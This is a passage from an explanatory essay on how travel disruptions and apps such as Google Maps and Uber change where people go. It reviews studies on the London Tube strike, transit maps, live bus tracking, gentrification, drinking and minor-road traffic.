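Training helped participants think of places, and they listed 80 per cent of the familiar neighbourhoods where they had trained. Training in a new neighbourhood had an additional effect that narrowed the gap with familiar ones, but only on the first of the three days.

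An app that names a place could help with this problem, but people would still be averse to going there for the first time. Many of the Nairobi workers were like the diner who needed both the restaurant listing and the cheap ride.

### Two to four months later

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Two to four months after the training, the researchers invited participants to a five-minute paid survey in one of the neighbourhoods. When the pay was below 500 shillings, visiting a new neighbourhood during the training raised attendance there about two-thirds as much as long-standing familiarity did, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. At higher pay, about 80 per cent of people came, whichever neighbourhood the survey was in.

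In follow-up surveys, participants also reported going back to the new neighbourhoods to look for work, run errands and enjoy themselves, but there was no detectable increase in reports of working there. These results are self-reported, and the researchers could track the locations of only 15 per cent of the sample.

If a single visit has lasting benefits, it is puzzling that workers had not already gone on their own initiative. A worker who could earn 20 shillings a day more in a new neighbourhood would recover a 112-shilling cost in six working days. But Dean and colleagues did not measure what each neighbourhood offered outside the experiment, so the workers may have been missing very little. A strike in London provides better evidence that people overlook options that would suit them.

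### A strike on the London Underground

In February 2014, a two-day strike shut 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied what commuters did once the stations reopened. They followed 18,113 people who had taken the Underground every working morning, using records from the Oyster cards that passengers tap when they enter and leave the network.

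Some commuters had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. Those who then had to change it were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others in this group to be using different stations on 14 February. In *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), Larcom and colleagues describe this as around one in 20 commuters keeping a new route.

That figure depends on who counts as affected. Some people who changed route during the strike may have been more willing to change anyway, which would make 5.4 too high. For people whose usual station had shut, the difference was 2.6 points. This is probably too low, because the comparison group includes commuters whose own stations stayed open but who normally changed trains at one that shut. The data end eight days after the strike, so they don't show how many people kept their new route for months.

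Affected commuters, including those who returned to their old route, saved an average of about 20 seconds per journey after the strike. During the strike, they lost about 4.5 minutes on each trip, or 18 minutes over two days of commuting both ways. At 40 seconds a day, the average commuter would recover that time in 27 working days, if the saving lasted.

These commuters could have tried the other routes at any time. Larcom and colleagues calculated that avoiding the best untried route made sense only if trying it for a single day cost the equivalent of more than £380. They considered that implausible and concluded that people experiment too little. The 2017 published version also argues that the cost of searching alone is unlikely to explain the behaviour. However, the £380 figure assumes that commuters expected gains as large as those the strike revealed. Someone who wrongly believed that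 their route was already the best would have seen no reason to look for another.

The Tube map may have encouraged that belief. It shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many passengers paid £4.70 for the 20-second ride. Larcom and colleagues found that affected commuters who used stations in more distorted parts of the map were less likely to go back to their old journey. The pattern was statistically detectable in seven of their twelve estimates. This pattern suggests that the strike corrected people's beliefs about the network without changing what they wanted from a commute.

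These commuters had missed better routes even though online journey planners were already available in 2014. A planner can't correct commuters who never open it because they wrongly think they know the best way.

### Distances on the map and minutes on the screen

In *Mind the Map!*, Guo (2010) measured the Tube map's influence on passengers' routes more directly, using surveys from 1998 to 2005 in which passengers reported where they entered, changed trains and left. For 18,894 trips with more than one reasonable route, Guo compared each route's length on the printed map with its actual travel time.

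Map length had about twice as much influence as travel time on which route passengers chose. They were about 0.4 per cent less likely to choose a route that looked 10 per cent longer on the map, and about 0.2 per cent less likely to choose one that took 10 per cent more time on the train. Even for passengers who used the Underground at least five days a week, map length had 1.7 times as much influence as travel time.

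The way the map draws an interchange also seemed to affect where people changed trains. The map shows Victoria and Oxford Circus as simple dots, although changing trains there is fairly difficult. Guo estimated that this attracted about 960 extra transfers per weekday at Victoria and about 516 at Oxford Circus. Oxford Circus handled more than 110,000 transfers a day, so the effect there was less than half a per cent.

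Guo did not randomly assign maps to passengers, so routes that look short on the map may have attracted people for other reasons, such as being simpler to follow. A later paper, *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, raises doubts about how well Guo's results hold in practice, because people's knowledge of a city may interact with the visual biases of its map.

Transit maps might also influence where people choose to go, though Guo found no studies that had tested this. The Tube map shrinks distances in the suburbs, and Guo mentions that some historians think the Underground adopted it in the 1930s largely to promote housing on land it owned there.

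Navigation apps show minutes instead of distances, and travellers can compare those minutes with their own experience. Peer, Tomori and colleagues (2025), in *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices*, asked 1,321 residents of Vienna how long a journey would really take them if the stated time was 30 minutes. A random half were told to imagine that the figure came from Google Maps, and the others that it was an accurately measured average.

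| | Google Maps shows 30 minutes | Accurate average is 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 30.6 | 33.0 |
| Cycling | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| Public transport | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Car | 32.2 | 32.1 |

*Average time, in minutes, that respondents expected the journey to take them.*

People expected to take between 2 and 11 per cent longer than Google Maps indicated. They also expected to take longer than an accurate average, so the gap does not show that they distrusted Google in particular. Because a representative group can't on average be slower than the average traveller, many respondents may have overestimated their own travel times, as Peer and colleagues note that travellers tend to do.

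Respondents then made eight imaginary choices between walking, cycling, public transport and driving, with times and prices for each. The researchers wanted to know whether people adjusted the stated times to match their expectations. For example, someone who thinks public transport takes 10 per cent longer than the app shows should treat a displayed 20 minutes as 22 if she acts on that belief, or as 20 if she takes the number at face value.

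People adjusted the displayed time only to a limited extent, and mainly when they expected to be faster. Someone who thinks the app underestimates a journey may therefore still choose as if the number were right. Peer and colleagues cite earlier research that found Google Maps' driving times left out the time needed to park and walk to the car, while its public transport times included walking. An app that leaves out this time would make driving look faster than it is, and many users would not correct for it.

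The choices were hypothetical, though, and respondents had little information besides the numbers they were shown. About 30 per cent said they had ignored what they were told about the source of the times. People choosing a real journey might rely more on experience, although Guo's frequent passengers seem to have relied on the map as well.

### Suggestions that commuters ignored

Other attempts to influence travel have had almost no effect. In *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments*, Kristal and Whillans (2019) tried to reduce the number of airport employees who drove to work alone, in experiments involving 68,915 employees. They tested letters and emails about carpooling, a free bus trial with follow-up letters, and personal travel plans. In an earlier staff survey, 41 per cent of solo drivers had said they would share a car if they found someone with a similar commute.

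Only 3 of the 14,987 employees who received a carpooling letter changed how they commuted, compared with 4 of the 39,900 who did not receive one. The letter that produced the most website visits also produced the fewest registrations, so ranking the letters by visits would have put the least effective one first.

The bus trial did no better. About 1.1 per cent of the employees who received the offer changed their commute, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who didn't receive it. Employees with personal travel plans cut their solo driving by 0.61 days, compared with 0.62 days for those without plans. Kristal and Whillans report that 29 fewer people drove alone across the five experiments, but even that figure seems to overstate the effect, because it appears to compare raw counts from groups of different sizes.

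A result can fall short of statistical significance because the study was too small. Kristal and Whillans therefore also tested whether they could rule out effects above a chosen minimum size. They could in four of the five experiments, but not in the one that used carpooling letters.

In *Some of the difficulties of driving behavior change*, Kristal and Whillans point out that most successful nudges target decisions people make rarely, such as enrolling in a pension, whereas commuting is a daily habit. Carpooling also offers the driver little, because less traffic and cleaner air depend on many other people changing too. Kristal and Whillans expect better results from nudging one-off decisions, such as which car to buy, or from stronger measures such as parking bans.

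This helps explain the difference from the other experiments. The Tube map and the Vienna travel times gave people information while they were choosing between routes or modes, but a letter about carpooling reaches someone who may have decided how to travel years ago. To change that person's mind, the letter has to get them to reconsider and then offer something better.

Making the trip matters too, but it isn't enough. The Nairobi workers went to the new neighbourhoods as part of their paid training, and the London commuters had little choice, whereas the airport employees could ignore the free bus. Even in London, most people went back to their old route after trying another, presumably because the old one suited them better.

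Larcom and colleagues suggested that journey planners could encourage travellers to try new routes. The airport results suggest that such a prompt would work best while someone is already planning a trip, and only if the new route is better for that person. An app with data on both routes could check this before suggesting the new one, which was not possible with the letters to airport employees.

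## What changed when Google Maps features and Uber reached new cities

An experiment that gives a few hundred riders a discount doesn't change the rest of the city. When an app reaches everyone in a city, restaurants may open in neighbourhoods its users can now get to, rents may change, and people who never install it may end up with different choices. Companies almost never launch an app in randomly chosen cities, but they launch in some cities years before others, and economists use those differences in timing to estimate what the app changed.

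### How a staggered launch comparison works

A staggered launch comparison estimates a service's effect by comparing places that received it earlier with places that received it later or not at all. Suppose a map app starts showing live bus locations in one city in 2015 and in a second city in 2018. Between 2014 and 2017, bus trips per resident rise from 50 to 54 a year in the first city and fall from 40 to 38 in the second. If the first city had also lost two trips, it would have ended at 48 instead of 54, so the estimated effect of the feature is 6 trips per resident a year, or 12.5 per cent.

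Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2024), in *Transportation Technology and Gentrification*, set out two assumptions behind the method. One is that the cities would have changed by the same amount without the launch. The first city can start with more bus trips, as long as it too would have lost two. The other is that nobody reacts before the launch. If a restaurateur opens in March because Uber is coming in June, the "before" figure will be too high and the estimated effect too low.

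The parallel trends assumption fails if a company chooses its launch dates by looking at trends. If Uber had launched first in cities where nightlife was already growing, the number of bars would have risen after it arrived even if nobody took a ride. Agarwal and colleagues found that the timing of Uber's and Lyft's launches depended mainly on a city's population and not on its average income or unemployment. Gorback (2020), in *Your Uber Has Arrived*, found that UberX, the company's standard service, also came sooner to cities with higher earnings, more graduates and more new restaurants. But Gorback tested these factors one at a time, and big cities tend to have all of them, so the pattern may reflect city size. Researchers usually check whether trends in the early and late cities already differed before the launch. Finding no difference is reassuring, but it can't rule out the effect of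 something else that happened in the same year.

Another flaw in older versions of the method is that they also compare cities just getting the service with cities that already have it. Suppose the live bus feature adds two more trips per resident each year for the first four years, as more people discover it. In 2018 the second city gains its first two trips per resident and the first city gains another two, so comparing them suggests that the launch had no effect. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by comparing each city only with cities still waiting for the service. Many earlier studies of ride-hailing didn't do this, and Hall thinks redoing them could change what researchers believe about its effects.

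Those beliefs are not very settled. Hall cites a 2026 meta-analysis in which estimates of ride-hailing's effect on public transport ridership range from a 38.9 per cent fall to a 146 per cent rise, with an average near zero. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between cities, since a ride-hailing app should affect New York and Phoenix differently, but some probably comes from the studies' methods.

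### Live bus and train times in Google Maps

Jerch, La Nauze and Peng (2026), in *Navigating Change*, studied the Google Maps feature that shows passengers the live location of their bus or train. They collected data on when 128 transit systems got the feature, and estimated that it raised ridership per head by 14 per cent after three years.

That is an increase over what ridership would otherwise have been. Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues report in *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?* that ridership fell by 15 per cent on buses and 3 per cent on rail between 2012 and 2018. A bus system that would otherwise have lost 15 per cent of its passengers, but gained 14 per cent from the feature, would still end up with 3 per cent fewer than it started with, and its managers could easily conclude that live tracking had no effect.

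Jerch and colleagues found the same switch from cars to public transport in surveys of commuters. They describe the evidence for cleaner air as only suggestive. In an interview with Gorey (2025), in *And Then There Were Numbers*, Jerch gave an earlier estimate of 13 per cent and called the feature a fairly cheap way to get people to travel with lower emissions.

The effect was largest in the most complex transit systems, and Jerch and colleagues conclude that Google Maps saves passengers mental effort. A passenger has more to work out in a city with dozens of bus lines than in a town with one, including which line to take, where to change and whether the connection will be there. Saving that effort makes the trip less of a burden, so the effect could occur even if commuters liked buses no more than before.

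The feature may also have made some drivers consider the bus for the first time. Either effect would mean more bus passengers and fewer cars on the road. A survey before the launch could help distinguish the two by asking drivers whether they had ever looked up the bus and what had put them off.

Transit agencies have to supply the live data, and an agency that has just paid for trackers may also be improving its buses in other ways. If so, the estimated effect of Google Maps would include the effect of better buses. But Jerch and colleagues found much smaller effects when other navigation apps offered live tracking. Better buses should attract passengers whichever app shows them, so service improvements are a less likely explanation, unless they happened to coincide with Google's launch but not its rivals' launches.

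### Why New York's bus tracker had a smaller effect

New York began introducing its own live bus information in 2011, one borough at a time. In *The impact of real-time information on bus ridership in New York City*, Brakewood, Macfarlane and Watkins (2015) followed ridership for three years and estimated that the information added about 118 trips per route on an average weekday, an increase of 1.7 per cent for the median route. The gain may have occurred only on the largest routes, which added about 340 trips each, or 2.3 per cent.

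New York's bus network is about as complex as any in the country, yet live bus times did not have a large effect there, which suggests that complexity isn't all that matters. One possible explanation is that a tracker is most useful to people who already know which bus they want. Google Maps shows the live time as part of a planned journey, and many drivers already have the app open to check the traffic, so a driver who would never look for a bus tracker can come across a convenient bus. This would also help explain why Jerch and colleagues found such small effects from other apps.

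The two figures measure somewhat different things. Jerch and colleagues looked at systems three years after launch, whereas most New York boroughs had live information for less than three years during the study by Brakewood and colleagues, when fewer people owned smartphones. But if some passengers moved from untracked routes to tracked ones, even 1.7 per cent is too high.

### New restaurants and bars

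Unlike live bus times, which help people use an existing service, Uber added a new one. *Ride-Sharing and the Geography of Consumption Industries* (Norris and Xiong, 2023) examined nightlife, food, recreation and retail businesses, and found "large and significant growth" after Uber came to a city. The paper attributes this growth to people getting around more because travel had become cheaper and easier.

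Norris and Xiong used the exact boundaries of Uber's service areas as well as the launch dates. Neighbourhoods just inside and just outside a boundary share the same local economy, so a general boom should help both. If bars multiply only on the inside, Uber is a more plausible cause. However, a bar that moves from outside to inside widens the gap between the two sides by two without adding a bar to the city. Comparing whole cities by launch date helps, because such a move leaves the city's total unchanged.

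Gorback asked where in a city the new restaurants opened. The study covered 34 large American cities and grouped their zip codes by how long the average resident would take to reach them by public transport. In the hard-to-reach zip codes, the number of restaurants was growing by about 6 per cent a year before UberX arrived and by about 10 per cent a year afterwards. When Gorback sorted zip codes by driving time instead, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance, which makes sense if Uber mainly helped people get to places that were hard to reach without a car.

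Gorback also checked dentists and dry cleaners, which few people cross a city at night to visit. If they had increased as much as restaurants did, that would have suggested the neighbourhoods were growing for some other reason. Hard-to-reach zip codes gained 0.63 more restaurants a year than other areas did, but only 0.13 more dentists and 0.07 more dry cleaners. The gap is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because there are far fewer dry cleaners than restaurants, and the same percentage growth would add fewer of them.

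*Your Uber Has Arrived*, an earlier article by Gorback for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, looks at New York in more detail. Around the time Uber took off, the share of the city's net new restaurants (openings minus closures) outside Manhattan rose from under 40 per cent to nearly 80. This could be because Queens and Brooklyn were gaining restaurants faster or because Manhattan was gaining them more slowly.

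The taxi records are more direct evidence about where people went. Yellow-cab passengers who started in Manhattan became 14 per cent more likely to go to another borough after Uber arrived in 2012. Gorback interprets this as a change in where New Yorkers wanted to go, with taxi trips shifting toward the new restaurants.

The increase could also reflect a change in who still took yellow cabs. Suppose 7 of every 100 yellow-cab trips from Manhattan left the borough, and Uber then took 12 of the 93 that stayed within it. Then 7 of the remaining 88 trips would leave, a 14 per cent higher share, even though no one's destination had changed. Uber had about 18 per cent of Manhattan pick-ups by June 2015, but this would raise the share of yellow-cab trips leaving Manhattan only if Uber took proportionally more of the trips within the borough. New York also introduced green taxis in 2013 to serve areas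 that yellow cabs neglected, so someone dining in Queens had another new way to get home besides Uber.

Between April 2014 and June 2015, combined monthly pick-ups by Uber, yellow cabs and green cabs outside Manhattan rose from around 2 million to around 3 million, while Manhattan's stayed at about 15 million. Some of the passengers outside Manhattan would otherwise have taken a bus or driven, so not all of the extra million pick-ups were new journeys.

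### House prices and who moves in

If Uber makes a neighbourhood easier to live in, more people will want to live there. Agarwal and colleagues examined this in 312 American metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2019. In the most urban zip codes, house prices rose by an average of 9 per cent over the four years after ride-hailing arrived, and rents by 6 per cent. The number of households with incomes above $50,000 grew by 3.5 per cent, and the number below that fell by about 0.8 per cent. Residents' average age fell slightly, and the share of households claiming a tax credit for children fell by about 6 per cent.

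Gorback's estimates are smaller, and the two studies disagree about whether the population changed.

| | Gorback | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied | Hard-to-reach zip codes in 34 large cities | The most urban zip codes in 312 metropolitan areas |
| Compared mainly with | Easier-to-reach zip codes in the same cities | Similar zip codes where ride-hailing had not yet arrived |
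| House prices | Up about 4% | Up 9% |
| Rents | Up 1% | Up 6% |
| Residents | No detectable change in numbers, earnings or education | More high-income households, fewer with children |

Both could be right. If Uber raised house prices throughout a city, Gorback's comparison would capture only the extra increase in the hard-to-reach parts. The places studied also differ, since the densest neighbourhoods usually have the best public transport. Gorback's house price estimate is also borderline statistically significant.

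Still, a 9 per cent rise in house prices is surprisingly large for an app to cause. Agarwal and colleagues mention an estimate that New York's Second Avenue Subway extension raised property prices by 8 per cent. Ride-hailing accounted for only 0.4 per cent of Americans' trips in 2022, according to Hall, although those trips are concentrated in cities and among people with money, so the effect there would be larger than the national share suggests.

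American city centres had been gentrifying for two decades by the time of the study, and Uber reached the largest cities first. If their centres were also recovering faster from the 2008 financial crisis, part of that recovery would look like an effect of Uber. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the early cities were pulling ahead of the later ones in the two years before launch. They also compared urban with suburban zip codes in the same metropolitan area. This removes the effect of a boom across the whole area, but not the effect of a boom confined to the centre.

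Agarwal and colleagues' best check comes from Austin, Texas, where urban rents fell by around 2 per cent after Uber and Lyft temporarily left in May 2016. A general revival of city centres would not explain why rents fell when the companies left. But this is only one city, and the fall is a third of the size of the rise they found elsewhere.

### A ride home and another drink

People often use ride-hailing to get home from a night out, and whether they can get home safely also affects how much they drink.

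Teltser, Lennon and Burgdorf (2021), in *Do ridesharing services increase alcohol consumption?*, compared answers to a national health survey as UberX spread across American cities between 2009 and 2017. They estimate that people aged 21 to 64 drank 5.4 per cent more once UberX was available. The average had been about 13 drinks a month, so the increase is roughly two drinks every three months. People drank on 2.7 per cent more days and had 3.6 per cent more drinks per drinking day.

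Binge drinking (at least five drinks on one occasion for a man or four for a woman) rose by 5.1 per cent, but this could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for people aged 21 to 34, whose binge drinking rose by 9.5 per cent.

Zhou (2020), in *Ride-Sharing, Alcohol Consumption, and Drunk Driving*, also found more binge drinking after Uber arrived, but no change in the number of days on which people drank or in how often they drove drunk. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Teltser and colleagues found a 2.7 per cent increase in drinking days, which is small enough to miss, and they had an extra year of data and more Uber launches. But both studies used the same survey, so their agreement about binge drinking is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

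Other findings support the view that Uber caused the increase in drinking. Teltser and colleagues found no increase among people over 65, few of whom had smartphones. The effect was larger in cities with poor public transport, where getting home had been harder. Employment rose by 3.5 per cent in bars, compared with 1.2 per cent in full-service restaurants, where people drink less heavily. Their main estimates come from the older version of the staggered launch method, but adding cities that never had UberX barely changed the results.

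Uber's arrival can lead people to drink more even if they don't like alcohol more than before. Suppose the diner has driven to the restaurant. She values a second glass of wine at 2, but the risk and worry of driving home after it at −3, so she stops at one. If she can take an Uber home, she avoids that risk and worry and has the second glass. An analysis of only her journey would show a switch from car to taxi but leave out the extra glass of wine.

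Alcohol is habit-forming, however, so the effect of a lower cost may extend beyond the nights when people take an Uber. Someone who gets used to a second glass on those nights may start pouring one at home. Researchers could test this by checking whether the increase in drinking in Austin persisted after Uber and Lyft left.

### Why drunk driving may not fall

Ride-hailing should make roads safer if drinkers use it instead of driving. Uber reported in 2015 that drunk-driving arrests in Seattle had fallen by 10 per cent when it arrived. Most of the studies that Teltser and colleagues review also find fewer crashes, deaths or arrests, but one found no change and another found 0.5 to 1.5 per cent more alcohol-related accidents and deaths. More recent work that Hall cites used detailed records of where and when ride-hailing was active, and found that it reduced traffic deaths of all kinds by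 5.2 per cent in the areas it served.

Teltser and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because Uber also affects people who don't use it. A night out is more fun when other people are out too, so if Uber brings more people to the bars, some of their friends will come along, and some of those friends will drive. Suppose ten people who used to drive home drunk now take an Uber, while the livelier bars attract ten others who drive home drunk. Drunk driving stays the same and drinking goes up, which is what Zhou found.

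They also describe someone who drives to a bar intending to take an Uber home, gets drunk and drives home instead. Without Uber, that person might have stayed in. It is hard to say Uber helped him do what he wanted, since he had made a sensible plan and probably didn't foresee that drinking would lead him to abandon it.

### People who never open the app

An app can also affect trips on which nobody uses it. Hall gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can rely on ride-hailing in an emergency. She now takes public transport on most days and occasionally calls a ride. Without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven, even though her rides seem to replace bus trips.

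The effects reach people who have never installed the app, because businesses move to where the customers are. A neighbour of the diner might rate the restaurant across town at 9 but subtract 5 for the trip, leaving 4, so she eats at the cafe, which scores 5. Once other customers can arrive by Uber, the restaurant opens a branch on her street. She subtracts only 1 for that trip, so the branch scores 8 and she stops going to the cafe, even though her tastes and everything on her phone are the same as before.

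If Uber then left the city, the branch might survive on local customers, and she would keep eating there. Removing the app brings back the old travel costs, but it doesn't close the restaurants that opened because of the app. So a change that outlasts the app is even weaker evidence of new tastes across a whole city than of a new taste in one person.

The neighbour who liked the cafe best may lose out if so many other customers start riding across town that it closes. Some venues also lose visitors in simulations of recommendation apps. Gorback's figures don't show how many restaurants closed, because they subtract closures from openings. A neighbourhood that gained six restaurants and lost five looks the same as one that gained one and lost none.

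Gorback estimates that easier travel was worth about $52 a month to the average renter, but that higher rents offset more than half of this. Including the value of the new restaurants, renters gained about $28 a month overall and homeowners about $110. These are averages over all residents. A renter who never took an Uber would have paid the higher rent without getting the cheaper trips, and could easily have ended up worse off.

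Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in credit records. After ride-hailing arrived, residents of urban zip codes who did not own a home became 42 per cent more likely to fall behind on their debts, while homeowners became 36 per cent less likely to. Those who did not own a home also became more likely to move away, but homeowners did not. A renter who leaves for a cheaper suburb will shop, eat and commute in different places, which is a large change caused by other people's use of an app.

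### Why city totals can't separate tastes from costs

These totals don't show whether Uber gave people more of a taste for going out or only lowered the cost. In one city, for example, Uber might cut the cost of reaching a restaurant from 5 to 3, while residents still rate the restaurant at 9. In another, it might cut the cost only from 5 to 4, but residents come to like the restaurant more and rate it at 10. Rating minus cost is 6 in both cities, so the restaurant attracts the same customers and earns the same money. Counts of restaurants, drinks or passengers would also be identical.

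The residents may also be different people. In a neighbourhood of 1,000 where 200 people go out every Friday, if 100 who stay at home move away and 100 who go out replace them, the number going out rises to 300. Residents seem to like nightlife more, although no individual has changed. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that ride-hailing attracts younger people without children, such moves must account for some of the new bars. They might also account for some of the drinking, although Teltser and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the people in the survey.

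*Ridesharing, Spatial Frictions, and Urban Consumption Patterns* (Zhang and Li, 2019) tracked the card payments of more than 10,000 customers of a large American bank who started using Uber or Lyft. Customers who used the services a lot began to buy things more often and in more zip codes, with the largest increase in restaurants and bars. Spending habits did not change among those who used the services only a few times.

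People decide how much to use Uber, so the cause could run the other way. Someone who makes new friends may go out more and take more rides. Zhang and Li looked for signs of this and found that customers' earlier spending did not predict how much they would use the services, but a friendship that began in the same month would not show up in earlier spending.

Zhang and Li have records for each person but do not test whether tastes changed. They assume that ride-hailing changes only the cost of a trip, not its value. If a customer came to enjoy restaurants more, and so ate out more often and in more places, they would attribute the whole increase to cheaper travel.

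The Cairo experiment came closer to an answer because the researchers set the price themselves and watched what the same riders did when it went back up. Uber and Lyft's departure from Austin offered a similar opportunity, and the fall in rents suggests that people had been paying for convenience through their rent. But rents mostly reflect the decisions of people looking for somewhere to live, so they are little evidence of whether long-time residents kept crossing the city to the same restaurants.

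## What traffic counts, location records and surveys add

Drivers all over Britain could install Google Maps or Waze as soon as each came out, so researchers can't compare cities that got the app early with cities that got it late, as they did with Uber. They have had to rely on traffic counts, phone location records and surveys, which are easier to collect than experimental results but harder to interpret.

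### Did apps send drivers down Britain's minor roads?

Metz argued that navigation apps were probably the main cause of a large rise in traffic on minor roads. According to official estimates, that traffic grew by 26 per cent, from 108 billion vehicle miles in 2010 to 136 billion in 2019. Traffic on major roads grew by only 12 per cent, which suggested a cause specific to minor roads.

The growth also appeared to be uneven. The Department for Transport can't count traffic on every back street, so each year it counts at a fixed sample of sites and assumes that traffic on other minor roads changed by the same proportion. Once a decade it checks the result against a much larger sample. The fixed sample had shown growth of only 6 per cent. After the 2019 check, the department raised that year's estimate by 19 per cent, with the largest regional correction, 35 per cent, in Yorkshire. Metz reasoned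 that if traffic had grown evenly, the fixed sample would have picked it up. If apps were sending drivers around traffic jams, we would expect uneven growth, because a lane far from any busy main road is useless as a detour.

Metz then considered other causes. Van traffic on urban minor roads had grown by 49 per cent, but vans were only 15 per cent of the traffic there. Schemes that keep cars out of residential streets push some onto neighbouring streets, but should reduce traffic overall. The remaining explanation was the apps, which let any driver use short cuts that only local people used to know.

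An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out a cause, and Metz had no data on which drivers used apps. It also fails if there was no unusual growth to explain, and Metz mentioned one reason to doubt the growth. Transport for London had estimated that traffic in the capital fell by 1.8 per cent between 2009 and 2018, while the national figures implied that it rose by 17.9 per cent. The discrepancy had prompted the Department for Transport to review its methods.

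In September 2022, five months after Metz's paper, the Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* cut the estimated growth in minor-road traffic between 2009 and 2019 from 26 per cent to 10. The 2019 check had included more busy roads than the 2009 one, so some of the apparent growth came from counting different roads. The department also corrected smaller errors, such as a 2009 record of 23,093 vehicles a day on a quiet road, where someone had probably counted the main road of the same name that runs beside it.

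| Minor-road traffic, 2009 to 2019 | Growth before the review | Growth after the review |
|---|---|---|
| All minor roads | 26% | 10% |
| London | 58% | 0% |
| Yorkshire and the Humber | 42% | 11% |
| Urban minor roads | 27% | 6% |
| Rural minor roads | 24% | 15% |
| B roads (the larger minor roads) | 33% | 1% |
| Smaller minor roads | 24% | 13% |

*Growth rates calculated from the department's traffic estimates.*

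Between 2010 and 2019, the years Metz used, the revised growth is about 11 per cent, slightly less than on major roads. Tom van Vuren, a transport modeller, made a similar comparison in TransportXtra and expected that some arguments based on the old figures would "need watering down". The revision affects Metz's argument more seriously, because the gap he wanted to explain has disappeared.

The revised pattern doesn't fit the argument either. Traffic jams are most common in towns, but traffic grew more slowly on urban minor roads than on rural ones, although the Department for Transport could not classify urban and rural roads consistently in 2009. Vans also explain more of the growth on urban minor roads. Their share was roughly a quarter on the old figures. On the revised figures it is about four-fifths if van traffic still grew by 49 per cent, or about half if the revision lowered van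 traffic in proportion to the rest. The 13 per cent growth on the smallest roads is the best remaining evidence for short cuts, but it is barely higher than the growth on major roads.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of apps on minor roads. If an app moves 2,000 cars a day from one back street to another, residents of both will notice, but the national total stays the same. Simulations have explored whether apps concentrate traffic in this way. Metz suggested a better test, which is to check whether traffic on real minor roads grew more beside congested main roads than elsewhere.

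Even if the test succeeded, it would not show that drivers' preferences had changed. A driver who takes a back street to save four minutes presumably wanted to arrive sooner all along.

### The widened M25

Metz's other case is the M25, the motorway that circles London, which gained an extra lane in each direction between junctions 23 and 27. Traffic rose well above the forecast, and after the first year it moved no faster than before the widening. Metz thinks much of the extra traffic was local drivers diverting onto the motorway, and that apps may have encouraged them. To illustrate, he looked up a journey from Barnet to Ware in Google Maps. The direct route was about 16 miles, but a detour along the M25 saved four minutes.

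Metz acknowledges that the data can't show what navigation apps contributed. A traffic counter records how many vehicles pass, but not where they came from or how their drivers chose the road. The planners' model had already predicted that local drivers would divert so much that the cost of driving further would cancel out nearly all the time non-business drivers saved. Earlier widenings of the M25 also brought only short-term relief. The extra traffic is therefore good evidence of induced travel, but hardly any evidence of what apps contributed.

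An app could still have made the effect larger. A driver in Barnet would struggle to find a four-minute saving by trial and error, especially on a longer route. To find out how many drivers the apps diverted, researchers would need records of individual journeys, ideally from drivers with and without an app.

### How often drivers follow the suggested route

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked 237 people how they used navigation apps. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* reports that 46 per cent of app users said they followed the suggested route on 80 to 99 per cent of trips, and another 25 per cent said they always did. Users generally wanted to save three to five minutes before changing route. *The Impact of Navigation Apps on Travel Behavior*, a poster of early results by Kiriazes, Watkins and colleagues, reports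 that people who ignored the app mostly preferred their usual route or found the suggestion too complicated.

Drivers who follow an app's route may have taken the same roads without it. If a driver follows the suggested route on 90 trips out of 100, but would have chosen the same roads anyway on 80 of those 90, the app has changed only 10 trips. Nearly half of the respondents used an app on their regular commute, when they presumably knew the way. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) found that people use navigation systems most often for time and traffic estimates, so many commuters may only be checking for delays.

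The sample was also unusual, because Kiriazes and colleagues recruited people at three Atlanta-area festivals in 2018, and festival-goers may not drive like everyone else. People also sometimes misjudge their own driving. Respondents thought apps made other drivers go faster through residential streets, but did not notice the same effect on themselves.

The researchers collected Google Location History from before and after a bridge on Interstate 85 in Atlanta closed, and again a year later. Like the London Underground strike, the closure forced people off their usual routes, so the records could have been used to check whether they followed an app and whether they later went back. But only 27 people shared their records. If 20 of them had kept a new route, the true share among drivers like them could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 89 per cent. The researchers recommended a larger sample.

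### Trips that riders say they would not have made

Surveys have asked ride-hailing passengers about induced travel, meaning trips they would not otherwise have made. Clewlow and Mishra (2017) surveyed adults in seven large American metropolitan areas. They collected 4,094 responses in two rounds and based their results on the second. About 22 per cent of ride-hailing users said they would not have made the trip without the service. According to UC Davis, 49 to 61 per cent of ride-hailing trips would not have been made at all, or would have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport.

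Alejandro Henao, a doctoral student in Colorado, drove for Uber and Lyft in 2016 and invited his passengers to fill in a survey. Henao and Marshall published the results in 2019. Auto Rental News reports that without ride-hailing, 12.2 per cent of the 311 passengers who answered would not have travelled, 22.2 per cent would have taken public transport, 19 per cent would have driven alone, and 11.9 per cent would have walked or cycled. An earlier survey, which *The impact of ride hailing on parking (and vice versa)* cites, found that 8 per cent would not have travelled.

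The estimates of added trips range from 8 to 22 per cent. The surveys covered different cities and asked different questions. Henao's passengers answered about one particular ride, whereas people answering a general survey have to summarise months of rides. A general survey also gives monthly riders the same weight as daily riders unless the researchers adjust for how often people ride.

A more basic problem is that the question assumes the destination would have been the same. Suppose an Uber takes the diner eight kilometres to the restaurant, and without it she would have walked one kilometre to the cafe. If Henao asks how she would have travelled, she can truthfully say "on foot". The survey then records that Uber replaced a walk, but not that it changed where she went or added seven kilometres to her trip. In Cairo, half-price rides mostly made trips longer, so a survey that counted only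 added trips would have missed most of the effect.

People may also be wrong about what they would have done, because they have to imagine being without the service while the rest of their life stays the same. The woman in Hall's example who sold her car might say she would have taken the bus, but without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven.

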